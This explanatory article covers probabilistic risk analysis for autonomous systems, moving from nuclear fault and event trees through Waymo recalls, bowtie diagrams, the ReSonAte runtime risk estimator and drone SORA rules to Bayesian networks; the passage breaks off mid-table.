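# Probabilistic risk analysis for autonomous and AI-controlled systems

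## What is probabilistic risk analysis, and why are AI-controlled systems hard for it?

Probabilistic risk analysis is a way of estimating how a technical system could cause harm, how often and how much. Engineers developed it for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear power plants, where the worst accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it, together with engineering judgment, to regulate reactors. Analysts now apply the same methods to cars, ships and drones whose software has learned its behaviour from data, but the methods suit these systems less well.

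### Three questions

A widely used definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario s, with a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole list of these triplets:

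R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk with a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. To build it, they sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst end. They find the common definition of risk, probability times consequence, misleading because the multiplication makes a rare disaster equal to a common mishap. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people has the same product as a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one, yet the two need different precautions.

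They also distinguish risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of possible harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. For a car, an obstruction in the road is a hazard, and the risk depends on how the car responds.

No list of scenarios is ever complete, as critics of early reactor studies insisted. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a line for "other", which covers every scenario nobody has thought of, and giving it a probability like the rest. There is always some evidence for that probability, because no such scenario has happened in all the years of operation so far. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns that record into an estimate. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the system under study differs from the one that produced the record.

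### Fault trees and event trees

An analyst builds a fault tree backward, from one unwanted event to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The branches join at either an OR gate, where any one fault is enough to cause the event above it, or an AND gate, where all the faults must occur.

The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) analyzes a pump that fills a pressure tank in 60 seconds. When the tank is full, a pressure switch opens, and a relay then cuts power to the pump. If the switch sticks, a timer should stop the pump, but it acts through the same relay. So the tank bursts if it is defective, OR the relay sticks, OR the pressure switch sticks AND something in the timer's circuit fails.

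A minimal cut set is a combination of faults just sufficient to cause the unwanted event. Two of this tree's five minimal cut sets are single faults, and three are pairs. The handbook assigns the defective tank a probability of 5 in a million and the stuck relay 30 in a million. The most likely pair has a probability of 1 in 100 million, assuming its two faults are independent. The five probabilities add up to about 35 in a million, and the relay accounts for 86% of that. An engineer with money for one improvement would therefore look at the relay before buying a better timer. The handbook also reports that students often miss the relay because they go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch.

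Event trees instead run forward from one initiating event and branch at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. The NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) uses a broken cooling pipe in a reactor as its standard case. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, that emergency cooling fails once in 100 demands, and that the equipment for trapping radioactivity also fails once in 100. The two safety systems create four possible paths, and the worst, on which both fail, has a probability of 1 in 100 million per year.

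That multiplication holds only if the two systems fail independently. If both run on one electricity supply that is down once in 1,000 demands, the worst path becomes about ten times more likely. A condition that makes several components or safety measures fail together, like the shared supply, is called a common cause.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scope application was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team had to estimate the risk because American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without melting any fuel. That record was too short to establish that melts were rare. If the true rate had been one melt per 200 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would still have been more than one in three.

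So the team broke the problem into parts, using event trees to define thousands of accident paths. It used fault trees to calculate the probability that each safety system on a path would fail, starting with failures of pumps and valves and errors by operators and maintenance workers, for which data did exist. Much of that data came from fossil-fuel plants and chemical works. The team then combined the releases of radioactivity with weather records and census figures. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

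In *The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history page, the commission's historian Thomas Wellock recounts that an outside review of Rasmussen's study praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The reviewers also objected to an executive summary that hid how uncertain the numbers were, and the NRC disowned the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, in 1979. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which Rasmussen's team had marked as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The accident could not confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000, but it showed that the team's trees had directed attention to the right places, and risk analysis returned to reactor regulation largely for that reason.

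Two of the study's cautions are relevant to software. The team wrote that nobody can prove that a set of trees is complete. It also warned against multiplying its result by 1,000 to get the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because those reactors would differ from the ones it studied.

### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Whether a pedestrian will step into the road in the next minute is a matter of chance, and collecting data will not change that. Risk analysts call this random, or aleatoric, variation. They may also not know how often pedestrians step into a given road. They can reduce this lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, by counting for long enough.

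A single probability estimate usually reflects both randomness and lack of knowledge. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case for a BMW system that lets the driver look away in motorway traffic jams. In one of its examples, a sensor has encountered 1,000 pedestrians and missed none. Each future miss would be a random event, but the probability of a miss is unknown, and a clean record does not make it zero. If every possible probability was equally plausible beforehand, the estimate after those 1,000 encounters is 1 in 1,002.

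Kaplan and Garrick handle this by replacing each single probability in the list with a distribution over how often the scenario would occur in the long run. One risk curve becomes a family of curves, and the spread between them shows how much the analyst does not know. Rasmussen's team did something similar with component failure rates, many of which it knew only to within a factor of 10 or 100. Werling and colleagues remark that chance and ignorance can be hard to separate, and that an analyst can compute a risk without separating them. The distinction still matters for deciding what to do next, because more test driving reduces ignorance but not the risk that comes from chance, as with the pedestrian. A slower car or better brakes would reduce that risk.

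### What changes when a learned component is in control

When a driverless car encounters an obstruction in its lane, its sensors must detect the obstruction, its software must identify it and choose between stopping and steering around it, and its brakes must act in time. The event tree for this sequence is quick to draw, but assigning probabilities to its branches is much harder because at least one step relies on a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

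A self-driving car can cause harm even when nothing in it has failed. On April 20, 2026, a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio. The software detected the water, slowed the car and drove in, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). The car was empty and nobody was hurt. News accounts of the recall that followed mention no broken sensor or faulty brake. The regulator put the share of the 3,791 recalled cars with the defect at 100%, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A table of failure rates cannot represent this kind of defect, because every car had the same behaviour and chance affected only which of them would meet deep water on a fast road.

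Fault trees can partly account for this. The *Fault Tree Handbook* distinguishes a failure, such as a relay that will not close, from a fault, which also includes a relay that closes properly but at the wrong moment because of a bad signal. Its example is a drawbridge that opens on command when the attendant gives the command at the wrong time. An analyst traces such a fault back to a device or person with a known error rate. In the flooded road example, the fault traces back to software that worked as built, and no handbook lists how often such software causes a fault.

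The second difficulty is that nobody can write down everything the car should do. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers departures from the specified behaviour and assumes the specification itself is safe. If the specification does not mention potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis will produce no requirement to prevent it. An obstruction could also be a mattress, a flood or a row of cones. *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (Geo News, 2026) lists Waymo's recalls over two years, which concerned situations rather than worn-out parts: towed vehicles, poles, stopped school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes.

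Specifications for ordinary machines have gaps too, but an engineer can usually tell from the design what the machine will do in a case the specification missed. With a learned component, the engineer has to test that case to find out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle for AI in general: classical risk analysis assumes that people can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail.

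Reliability also depends on operating conditions. The handbook can give its relay one failure probability, provided the relay works in the environment it was designed for. A car is designed for an operating domain, the roads, speeds and weather in which it is meant to drive, but its performance varies widely even within that domain. A dark object on wet asphalt is harder to detect at dusk than at noon. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. They write that engineers can improve the system but can never be certain that it will meet the requirement under a new combination of circumstances. The analyst therefore needs a probability for each set of conditions, and there are far more sets than tests. Rain can also be a common cause of failure, degrading several sensors at once, so multiplying the sensors'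 separate miss rates would understate the chance that they all miss an object. One way to model these dependencies is with Bayesian networks, which let one probability depend on other variables.

Software updates change the system being analysed. All the recalled cars received an interim update on the day of the San Antonio incident, with tighter weather limits and revised maps. Few industries can repair a whole fleet in a day, but the miles before an update were driven by a slightly different car. Rasmussen's team raised the same objection to extrapolating from the reactors of 1975 to those of 2000, though here the changes happen within weeks. After a change to the maps, most of the old evidence probably still applies. Retraining a network raises more doubt, because it can change behaviour in situations that nobody meant to affect. If analysts discard all earlier evidence after each update,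 they have almost none left, but if they keep all of it, they assume without proof that the new software behaves like the old. The estimate for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line is affected most, because its only support is a long clean record.

Finally, there may be no human to take over. When a driver is watching, an engineer can cap the force of a lane-keeping system so that the driver can always overrule it. In an example from Werling and colleagues, one lane-keeping lapse in 1,000 hours might then be acceptable, and test drives can demonstrate such a rate. This fallback is weaker once the driver may look away, and a robotaxi does not have it. A driver who saw the car slow down and then roll on toward the water would have braked. Without a driver, the car needs a far lower failure rate, too low for test driving alone to confirm in a reasonable time. But removing the driver also removes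 the driver's mistakes, and human mistakes dominated the failure probability of a number of systems in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

### Before deployment and during operation

An analyst can estimate a car's risk before it is allowed on the road, or the car's own software can estimate it while driving, but the two estimates measure different things.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the car hits an obstruction in 1 of every million encounters when the road is dry and in 1 of every 10,000 in heavy rain, and that 2% of encounters happen in heavy rain. The average is then about 3 in a million. A company or a regulator needs that average, and the uncertainty around it, to decide whether to release the car and within what operating domain. But the risk in heavy rain is more than 30 times the average, so the choice between driving on, slowing down and pulling over should be based on the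 probability given the present conditions.

Reactor analysts already do something close to this. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for six months. The analyst sets the pump's chance of working to zero, reruns the plant's model and sees how much the risk of core damage rose. A car would have to do the same calculation many times a minute, with rain, speed and sensor condition in place of the pump.

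A running risk estimate can use only what the car has detected. In spring 2026 Waymo's cars drove onto closed freeways at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Geo News reported that the cars had failed to recognise the closure signs on the ramps. A risk estimate based on the same perception software would have been calculated for an open road. Waymo decided to keep the cars off freeways until it had improved their response to closures. In late November it issued a further recall, covering 4,488 cars, after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix ready, and the cars were to stay off freeways for the time being, as Hale reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026).

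## How does a bowtie diagram turn barriers into a risk estimate?

A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at one central event. Causes are on the left and possible outcomes on the right, in the shape of a bow tie, with safety measures, or barriers, on the lines between them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, the oil and gas industry first used it for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Most bowties contain no numbers, but an analyst who can estimate how often each cause occurs and how often each barrier fails can multiply along the lines to get an accident rate. A computer in a car can repeat the calculation whenever the weather or the sensors change.

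### Drawing one for the car

The analyst first names the hazard, here an obstruction in the road. *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Clothier, Denney and Pai) treats a hazard as a normal part of the operation. Similarly, a car in a city meets obstructions all day, usually without incident.

The analyst then picks the top event, the point at which control over the hazard has been lost but harm can still be avoided. Here the top event is that the car is approaching the obstruction too fast. Threats that could cause this, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a stopped vehicle ahead, go on the left of the diagram. The consequence, a collision, goes on the right.

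The barriers come last. Between the threats and the top event is the driving network, a learned component that processes camera images and should slow the car in good time. It is a preventive barrier. Between the top event and the collision is an emergency braking system, which measures distance by radar and overrides the network when the car needs more room to stop than it has left. That is a recovery barrier. From left to right, the bowtie reads:

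pedestrian or stopped vehicle → network slows the car → approaching too fast → emergency braking → collision

*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a barrier in fault-tree terms as an AND gate, meaning that the sequence continues only if the threat occurs and the barrier fails.

The choice of top event is partly up to the analyst. In *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside drew several bowties for a NASA drone operation. In one, a piloted aircraft entering the drones' airspace is a threat that could lead to a loss of safe separation. In another, the same intrusion is the top event, and the diagram shows how it could happen. An analyst of the car could likewise draw a second bowtie with "the network does not notice the pedestrian" as the top event, to examine what could cause that failure.

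### What counts as a barrier, and what weakens it

A barrier must be able to stop the sequence of events. A camera cannot do that alone, because a person or system must also recognise the object in the image and apply the brakes. Clothier, Denney and Pai therefore treat a barrier as a set of controls working together, where a control is any device, procedure or practice that changes the risk. In the car's bowtie, the barrier is the whole chain from camera to brakes. A runtime monitor (software that checks whether sensors and surroundings are as expected) is not a barrier if it only raises an alarm that no person or system acts on. Better training data is not a barrier either, though it may make the network more dependable.

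Bowtie analysts call a condition that weakens a barrier an escalation factor. Glare and mud on the camera lens are escalation factors for the driving network, and heavy rain is one for the radar. A lens washer is a second-tier barrier because it protects the driving network from mud. In *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, Denney, Pai and Johnson propose treating each barrier as a small bowtie, with the barrier's failure as the top event and the escalation factors as threats. If mud covers the lens on 1 trip in 50 and the washer fails to clear it 1 time in 10, mud blocks the camera on 1 trip in 500.

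A barrier's reliability is different from its integrity. Reliability concerns every kind of failure, while integrity is the probability that the barrier does not fail in a dangerous way. The risk sum includes only dangerous failures. For example, a radar fault that stops the car in an empty street makes the emergency braking less reliable, but it is left out of the sum because it does not let the car run into an obstruction.

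### The arithmetic

Suppose the car has 100 encounters with obstructions in every 1,000 hours of driving, and that each of its two barriers fails 1 time in 10. These figures are made up and far too pessimistic for a real car, but they are easy to follow:

- 100 encounters × 0.1 = 10 occasions on which the car approaches too fast
- 10 occasions × 0.1 = 1 collision per 1,000 hours

The second 0.1 is the probability that emergency braking fails when the network has already failed, which may differ from the braking's failure rate over all encounters. The two are equal if the barriers fail independently. If a common cause such as heavy rain makes both fail, there will be more than one collision.

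The intermediate figure, the rate of alarming approaches, is also useful. Making either the network or the brakes twice as good would halve the number of collisions, but only the better network would reduce the number of alarming approaches. Ten alarming approaches per 1,000 hours are also much easier to observe than one collision, so a company can check the left half of the diagram against experience long before it can check the whole diagram.

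Denney, Pai and Johnson give a general rule that the probability of a whole path from a threat to the top event is the probability of the threat multiplied by the failure probabilities of all the barriers on that path. Their derivation assumes that the barriers fail independently of one another, and that they fail independently of the threats and top events. The second assumption implies, for example, that the network is no worse at detecting a pedestrian on nights when pedestrians are most likely to step out.

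When there are several threats, the analyst combines the probabilities of their paths to the top event. If one path has a probability of 0.01 and another 0.02, their sum is 0.03. The exact figure, if the paths are independent, is 0.0298, because the sum double-counts the cases in which both occur. Analysts who work with frequencies, such as encounters per hour, simply add them.

### ReSonAte: redoing the sum while driving

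A barrier's failure probability can depend on operating conditions, so a fixed value of 0.1 cannot be right both in clear midday weather and in a downpour. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), short for Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems, was an early attempt to let the numbers in a bowtie vary during operation. Developed at Vanderbilt University, it calculates risk for vehicles with learned components.

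Their bowtie for a simulated car is the one described above. It has two threats, pedestrians crossing (T₁) and vehicles in the car's path (T₂). The driving network serves as the preventive barrier against both (B₁ and B₂), and emergency braking is the recovery barrier (B₃). What they added is the state, written s, which has three parts: the faults now present in the car, the conditions around it, and the readings of its runtime monitors. Every threat has a rate R that may depend on s, and every barrier has a probability P of success that may depend on s. The rate of the top event in the present state is

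R(top | s) = R(T₁ | s) × [1 − P(B₁ | s)] + R(T₂ | s) × [1 − P(B₂ | s)]

and the collision rate is

R(collision | s) = R(top | s) × [1 − P(B₃ | s)]

This is the sum from the previous section, except that the 0.1s are now functions of the conditions. If the radar fails, P(B₃ | s) drops to zero, and every unsafe approach counts as a collision.

Before deployment nobody knows which state the car will be in, so the paper also gives a formula for the average over all states. This formula is weaker than the one for a known state because it averages the rate of the top event and the failure probability of the recovery barriers separately, then multiplies the two averages. If rain makes both the network and the radar worse, for example, the true average is higher than this product.

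The monitors supply much of the state. Each of the car's three cameras had one detector for blur and one for occlusion. The occlusion detector triggered when connected black pixels filled more than 15% of the image. Another monitor, a neural network trained on 6,000 images to compress and reconstruct pictures, checked for unfamiliar scenes. Such a network reconstructs images poorly when they differ from its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the scene is also unlike the data used to train the driving network.

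### Estimating a barrier's success from simulations

Hartsell and colleagues tested how often the driving network copes with a slow or stopped vehicle by running 300 simulated scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. To isolate this barrier, they put exactly one such vehicle and no pedestrians in each scene, and they varied the weather and camera faults. They counted the barrier as failed if the car ended up approaching the vehicle too fast.

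They then estimated the barrier's success separately for each blur and occlusion reading. If n scenes had a given reading, and the car approached too fast in k of them, the estimate is

P(B | reading) = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The same rule gave a miss probability of 1 in 1,002 for the sensor that had detected all 1,000 pedestrians. If, say, 50 scenes had a blurred left camera and the network failed in 9 of them, its estimated chance of success with that camera blurred is 1 − 10/52, or about 81%. The unfamiliar-scene monitor's reading is a continuous number, so the estimate for it comes from a fitted S-shaped curve.

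That left seven separate estimates for one barrier, six from the camera detectors and one from the monitor for unfamiliar scenes. Measuring every combination directly would have taken far more simulations, so the team combined them by formula. With m readings, it amounts to

P(B | all readings) = P(B | reading 1) × … × P(B | reading m) / P(B)^(m−1)

where P(B) is the barrier's overall success rate. Suppose the network succeeds 90% of the time overall, 80% with a blurred left camera and 70% with a blocked right one. With both faults, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.9, or about 62%.

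The method needs less data because it assumes the readings are independent, both overall and among the cases where the barrier succeeds. This assumption cannot hold exactly when two faults interact, and the formula can give success rates above 100%. For example, if the barrier succeeds 98% of the time when the left camera is clear, 98% when the right one is clear, and 90% overall, the formula gives a success rate of 107% when both are clear. The team also reused the estimates for stopped vehicles for pedestrians, after observing that the network handled the two about equally well.

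### How well the car's estimates matched its collisions

For the test, the simulated car drove through 46 scenes with varying cloud, rain and standing water. The researchers also brightened images and blurred or partly blocked the cameras. In one run, conditions were normal until the researchers raised the brightness at the 27th second. The estimated risk rose, and the car crashed 11 seconds later. Across six increasingly difficult scenes, each run 20 times, estimated and actual collisions rose together.

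Over the 608 runs in the main result, the car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute, which means about a 56% chance of at least one collision in any given minute. The rate was high because the experiment deliberately put a very bad driver in very bad conditions. ReSonAte's changing estimate scored better than the fixed average at predicting the number of collisions in each run, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what actually happened, so a figure closer to zero is better.

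The gap of 30.9 is a difference between two logarithms, although the paper calls it a likelihood ratio. The ratio itself is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion, and it is this large because it is a product over 608 runs. On average, ReSonAte assigned about 5% more probability to each run's observed outcome than the fixed rate did. This is very strong evidence that its estimates contain real information, but they give only a little information about any single minute of driving. Because collisions are partly due to chance, even a perfect risk estimate would not reveal which minute would contain one.

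The comparison favored the fixed rate in one way, because Hartsell and colleagues calculated it from the collisions that had occurred, which no one could have known beforehand. But a fixed rate is also easy to improve on, because it does not account for rain. They did not report comparing ReSonAte with anything in between, such as one rate for good weather and another for bad. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the bowtie and how much from knowing that conditions had worsened.

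ReSonAte predicted more collisions than occurred at rates above one per minute, and its estimates were closer at lower rates. A plausible cause is that the formula multiplies the effects of separate faults, although two faults in the same camera may do little more damage than one. Overestimating risk in terrible conditions is fairly harmless if the response is to stop the car. It matters more if the software has to choose between bad options, such as stopping in a live lane or driving on to the next exit.

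The test was also narrow, since only the weather and the faults changed while the map and the route stayed the same. The researchers seem to have used a few of the 46 scenes to estimate the barrier probabilities as well. The monitors checked for the same kinds of problems that the researchers then introduced. With clean lenses and good light, the monitors would probably not have warned that the vehicle had missed a road-closure sign.

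On 2021 hardware, each bowtie risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that tell it which state the car is in were much slower. One processing cycle took 24 milliseconds with the driving network alone and 217 with the monitors added. According to the paper, real-time systems have deadlines of tens of milliseconds, so the risk calculation was fast enough for a car, but the full cycle with monitors was too slow.

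The team also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The threat was an obstacle closer than 30 metres, and the top event was an obstacle closer than 5 metres. They estimated the probabilities from 350 simulations, then made one thruster lose power during a run. The estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 once the vehicle had redistributed the work among its other thrusters. The demonstration used a single run, and the researchers had not yet compared the figures with actual collisions.

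When the estimated risk passed a set threshold, the car could stop and the underwater vehicle could surface. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities were easy to estimate because both systems were prototypes that crashed often. A mature car might have no failures in the same 300 scenes.

### Bowties in drone operations

Drone operators have used bowties for the more traditional purpose of persuading a regulator before a flight. Most aviation rules are based on the assumption that somebody on board can look out of the window. That assumption fails when a drone flies out of its pilot's sight, so the operator must make a case for each new kind of flight. *Development of a Template Safety Case for Unmanned Aircraft Operations Over Populous Areas* (Clothier, Williams and Washington, 2015) offers the bowtie as a template for such cases, to classify the proposed safety measures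 and assess how much each contributes, alone and in combination.

Denney, Pai and Whiteside describe a safety case for NASA's plan to fly several small drones at once, some of them out of sight, over thinly populated land and in airspace open to other aircraft. In the main bowtie, the top event was a loss of safe separation from a piloted aircraft, and the consequence was a mid-air collision. The barriers included ground radar, avoidance manoeuvres, emergency procedures and an independent means of aborting the flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved the flights on the basis of the safety case. As far as Denney and his co-authors know, this was the first such approval in the United States.

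Denney, Pai and Johnson estimate how likely each barrier is to work in a simplified example from the same project. They give ground surveillance and avoidance manoeuvres a probability of 0.99 each, the independent abort 0.999, the pilot's actions 0.9 and the emergency procedures 0.5. These estimates are to the nearest order of magnitude and come from failure records, simulations and manufacturers' specifications, or from cautious assumptions where the analysts had none of these. If all five barriers stood on one path and failed independently, a threat would get past them 5 times in a billion. No flight trial could check a number this small, which comes from multiplying the five failure probabilities together. That multiplication assumes that whatever defeats ground surveillance has no effect on the manoeuvres, but in practice the manoeuvres depend on somebody knowing where the other aircraft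 is.

The same radar appeared in several of the project's bowties, and the same threat appeared under different hazards. Because analysts usually draw each diagram separately, a change to one could leave the others out of date. Denney, Pai and Whiteside addressed this with a single model of all the events and barriers, which they call a safety architecture. Software generates the individual bowties from this model and detects when one barrier appears twice on a path, because counting the same radar as two independent protections would make the operation look much safer than it is.

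A bowtie made for one operation may apply to another only in its general structure. Clothier, Denney and Pai compare the NASA trials with an Australian gas company's drone flights to inspect wells and pipelines. Both operations could end in a mid-air collision or a crash on the ground. NASA's drones flew close to airfields, so they were more likely to meet other aircraft. The Australian drone was heavier and flew higher, so a crash was more likely to kill anyone it hit, though fewer people lived below. Ground radar was a sensible barrier for NASA's confined range but impractical across the wide gas fields.

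### What the current drone rules retain

The most widespread use of bowties for drones has been indirect, through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, maintains this procedure for judging drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but do not require full aircraft certification. According to Denney, Pai and Johnson, version 1.0 was explicitly based on a bowtie whose central event was a drone operation out of control. Version 2.0 kept the structure but renamed the barriers on the left "operational safety objectives" and those on the right "mitigations".

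They admired the procedure's simplicity but objected to its arithmetic. An operator started with a ground risk class from 1 to 10 and subtracted points for each mitigation, so a class of 7 with mitigations worth 2 and 1 became a 4. Subtracting points makes sense only if every step stands for the same change in risk, but the classes were only ranks, which show that 7 is worse than 6 but not by how much. They also noticed that flying over a crowd scored 8 out of sight and 7 within sight, although nothing in the bowtie explained why a drone out of sight would be more likely to fall on someone.

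JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the current version, 2.5. This version keeps the bowtie's logic, although none of its seven figures is a bowtie. An operation is either in control or out of control, the same distinction that a top event marks. Seventeen safety objectives help keep the operation in control, and separate mitigations reduce the chance that a loss of control kills someone.

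Version 2.5 also sets firmer numerical targets. The target for deaths on the ground is less than one per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the limit is one per 10 million hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion hours where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. JARUS uses these targets to derive a maximum rate for losing control, and the stricter that rate, the more evidence the operator must supply. This reverses the bowtie calculation by dividing the target death rate by the chance that a loss of control kills someone. If, for illustration, one loss of control in 100 over a certain town would kill somebody, the operator may lose control at most once in 10,000 hours. Over farmland, where the chance might be one in 10,000, losing control once in 100 hours would meet the same target.

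Some of the earlier objections no longer apply. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2023) listed a quantitative model of ground risk among the main changes from version 2.0. The starting ground risk class now depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. JARUS has also moved flying within sight to the list of mitigations. EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 through *ED Decision 2025/018/R*, which also kept its version 2.0 guidance in force.

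These drone bowties provide only limited support for using the method on a car whose first barrier is a neural network. The main drone barriers were radar, pilots and written procedures, for which failure records or specifications often exist.

### Straight lines

A bowtie shows sequences that run one way, from threat to consequence, but real accidents often don't follow that pattern. Suppose a car's emergency braking works, but the car stops so abruptly that a lorry hits it from behind. In the bowtie, the barrier has succeeded and the sequence ends there. To represent the rear collision, the analyst needs another diagram in which hard braking is itself a threat, and nothing in the first diagram shows that another is needed. Feedback is equally hard to show. If a car often brakes for shadows, its operator may make the braking less sensitive, which weakens the barrier against hitting pedestrians.

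Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that bowties cannot express complex interactions between events, though they consider straight sequences sufficient for many common hazards. ReSonAte's bowties are stricter than most, because their paths may meet or divide only at the top event. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) likewise describes the diagrams as static pictures of logical dependence, to which an analyst must add any numbers separately.

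Defenders of bowties mostly value them for communicating risk rather than calculating it. DASA's *Bow Tie Methodology*, guidance for Australian defence aviation, recommends the bowtie because one simple picture shows both the risk and what each possible treatment would achieve. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly argues that non-specialists can follow it. In the NASA project, the FAA's staff wanted to see how all the barriers fitted together and then examine a few of them closely, such as the radar. A long fault tree would have contained more detail but been less useful for that discussion. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests bowties to AI developers for the same reason.

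Drawing the barriers also directs attention to things that people can maintain, test or replace. An engineer can see what to inspect from a barrier labelled "emergency braking" with "heavy rain" marked as a weakness, but not from a crash statistic. The UK's Military Aviation Authority presents its own examples, in *Bow tie methodology description of examples*, as a starting point for discussion rather than a final solution.

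Bowties are clear, but the Ministry of Defence lists as one drawback that they provide no way to judge whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient. It recommends the technique for cases that do not warrant quantifying the risk. Clothier, Denney and Pai call the risk assessment that bowties support inherently qualitative. They write that a simple numerical model is feasible but less accurate. A diagram with three barriers on every line can also look reassuring even if all three depend on the same camera, so that one fault could disable them all.

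How well a bowtie's straight line of events approximates an accident depends on the hazard. It is a fair approximation for an obstruction in the road, because the network acts first and the emergency braking second, within a few seconds, which leaves little time for anything else to intervene. ReSonAte's results fit this view. In a simulator, a very simple chain whose probabilities changed with the conditions was enough to separate dangerous minutes from safer ones. The approximation is poorer for the flooded road in San Antonio. An analyst might have drawn a barrier labelled "software detects the water and slows the car". The software did both before driving in, so the barrier would have passed a test.

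## What does a Bayesian network add to a bowtie?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. It is unrelated to neural networks such as the one that drives the car. It can represent everything in a bowtie and also the conditions that barriers share, so analysts use it where a bowtie's straight lines are too simple, for example when rain weakens two barriers at once. They can calculate in either direction, from the weather to the chance of a collision, or from a collision back to the likely weather.

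If an arrow runs from rain to emergency braking, rain is a parent of emergency braking. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. The arrows may not form a loop. The probability of any complete set of circumstances is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

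### Converting the diagram

A widely cited method for converting bowties into Bayesian networks comes from chemical process safety. Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte developed it in *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network* (2013) because events and barriers in a plant often depend on one another, and bowties represent these dependencies badly. Khakzad's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Khakzad Rostami, 2012), gives the conversion rules in full.

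Each event in the fault tree on the left of the bowtie becomes a node, with arrows from causes to effects. An event at the edge of the tree keeps its single probability, and each gate becomes a conditional probability table filled with zeros and ones. For an OR gate with two inputs, the table has four rows. The output has probability 0 if neither input has occurred, and 1 in the other three rows. If a fault usually but not always causes the event, the analyst can replace a 1 with, for example, 0.95, which an ordinary gate does not allow.

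On the right side of the bowtie, each barrier becomes a node with two states, "works" and "fails", and a final node lists the possible outcomes. An arrow joins one barrier to a later one only if the first barrier's failure changes the probability that the second fails.

The two halves then meet at the top event. Khakzad Rostami adds an arrow from the top event to any barrier whose chance of failing changes once the top event has happened. The thesis gives the example of a petrol leak that may meet a source of ignition. A bowtie treats the chance of ignition as fixed, but escaping petrol can generate static electricity, so the leak may make a spark more likely.

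The outcome node also gets an extra state, "safe", for when the top event does not occur. A bowtie has no such state, because its right half begins after control has been lost. For the car, the outcomes of an encounter with an obstruction would be a collision, an alarming approach that stops short of a collision, or nothing unusual. Hermann and Lampesberger (2026), in *Hagenberg Risk Management Process (Part 3)*, consider the safe state essential for monitoring, because a working system is in that state most of the time and most sensor readings are evidence for it.

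Khakzad Rostami converted a bowtie into a Bayesian network for a 2006 accident in Bellwood, Illinois. A heated tank of solvent had boiled, and its vapour spilled over the open top and caught fire, killing one person. The bowtie and the network gave the same probabilities for the outcomes, as they should, because the conversion adds no information. The benefit comes from what an analyst can do with the network afterwards.

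### Rain as a common cause

The car's bowtie gave one collision per 1,000 hours, based on 100 encounters and two independent barriers that each fail 1 time in 10. Suppose instead that it rains in 10% of encounters, and each barrier fails half the time in rain and 1 time in 18 when dry. In the Bayesian network, rain becomes a parent of both barriers.

| | Rain | Dry | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
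| Share of encounters | 10% | 90% | 100% |
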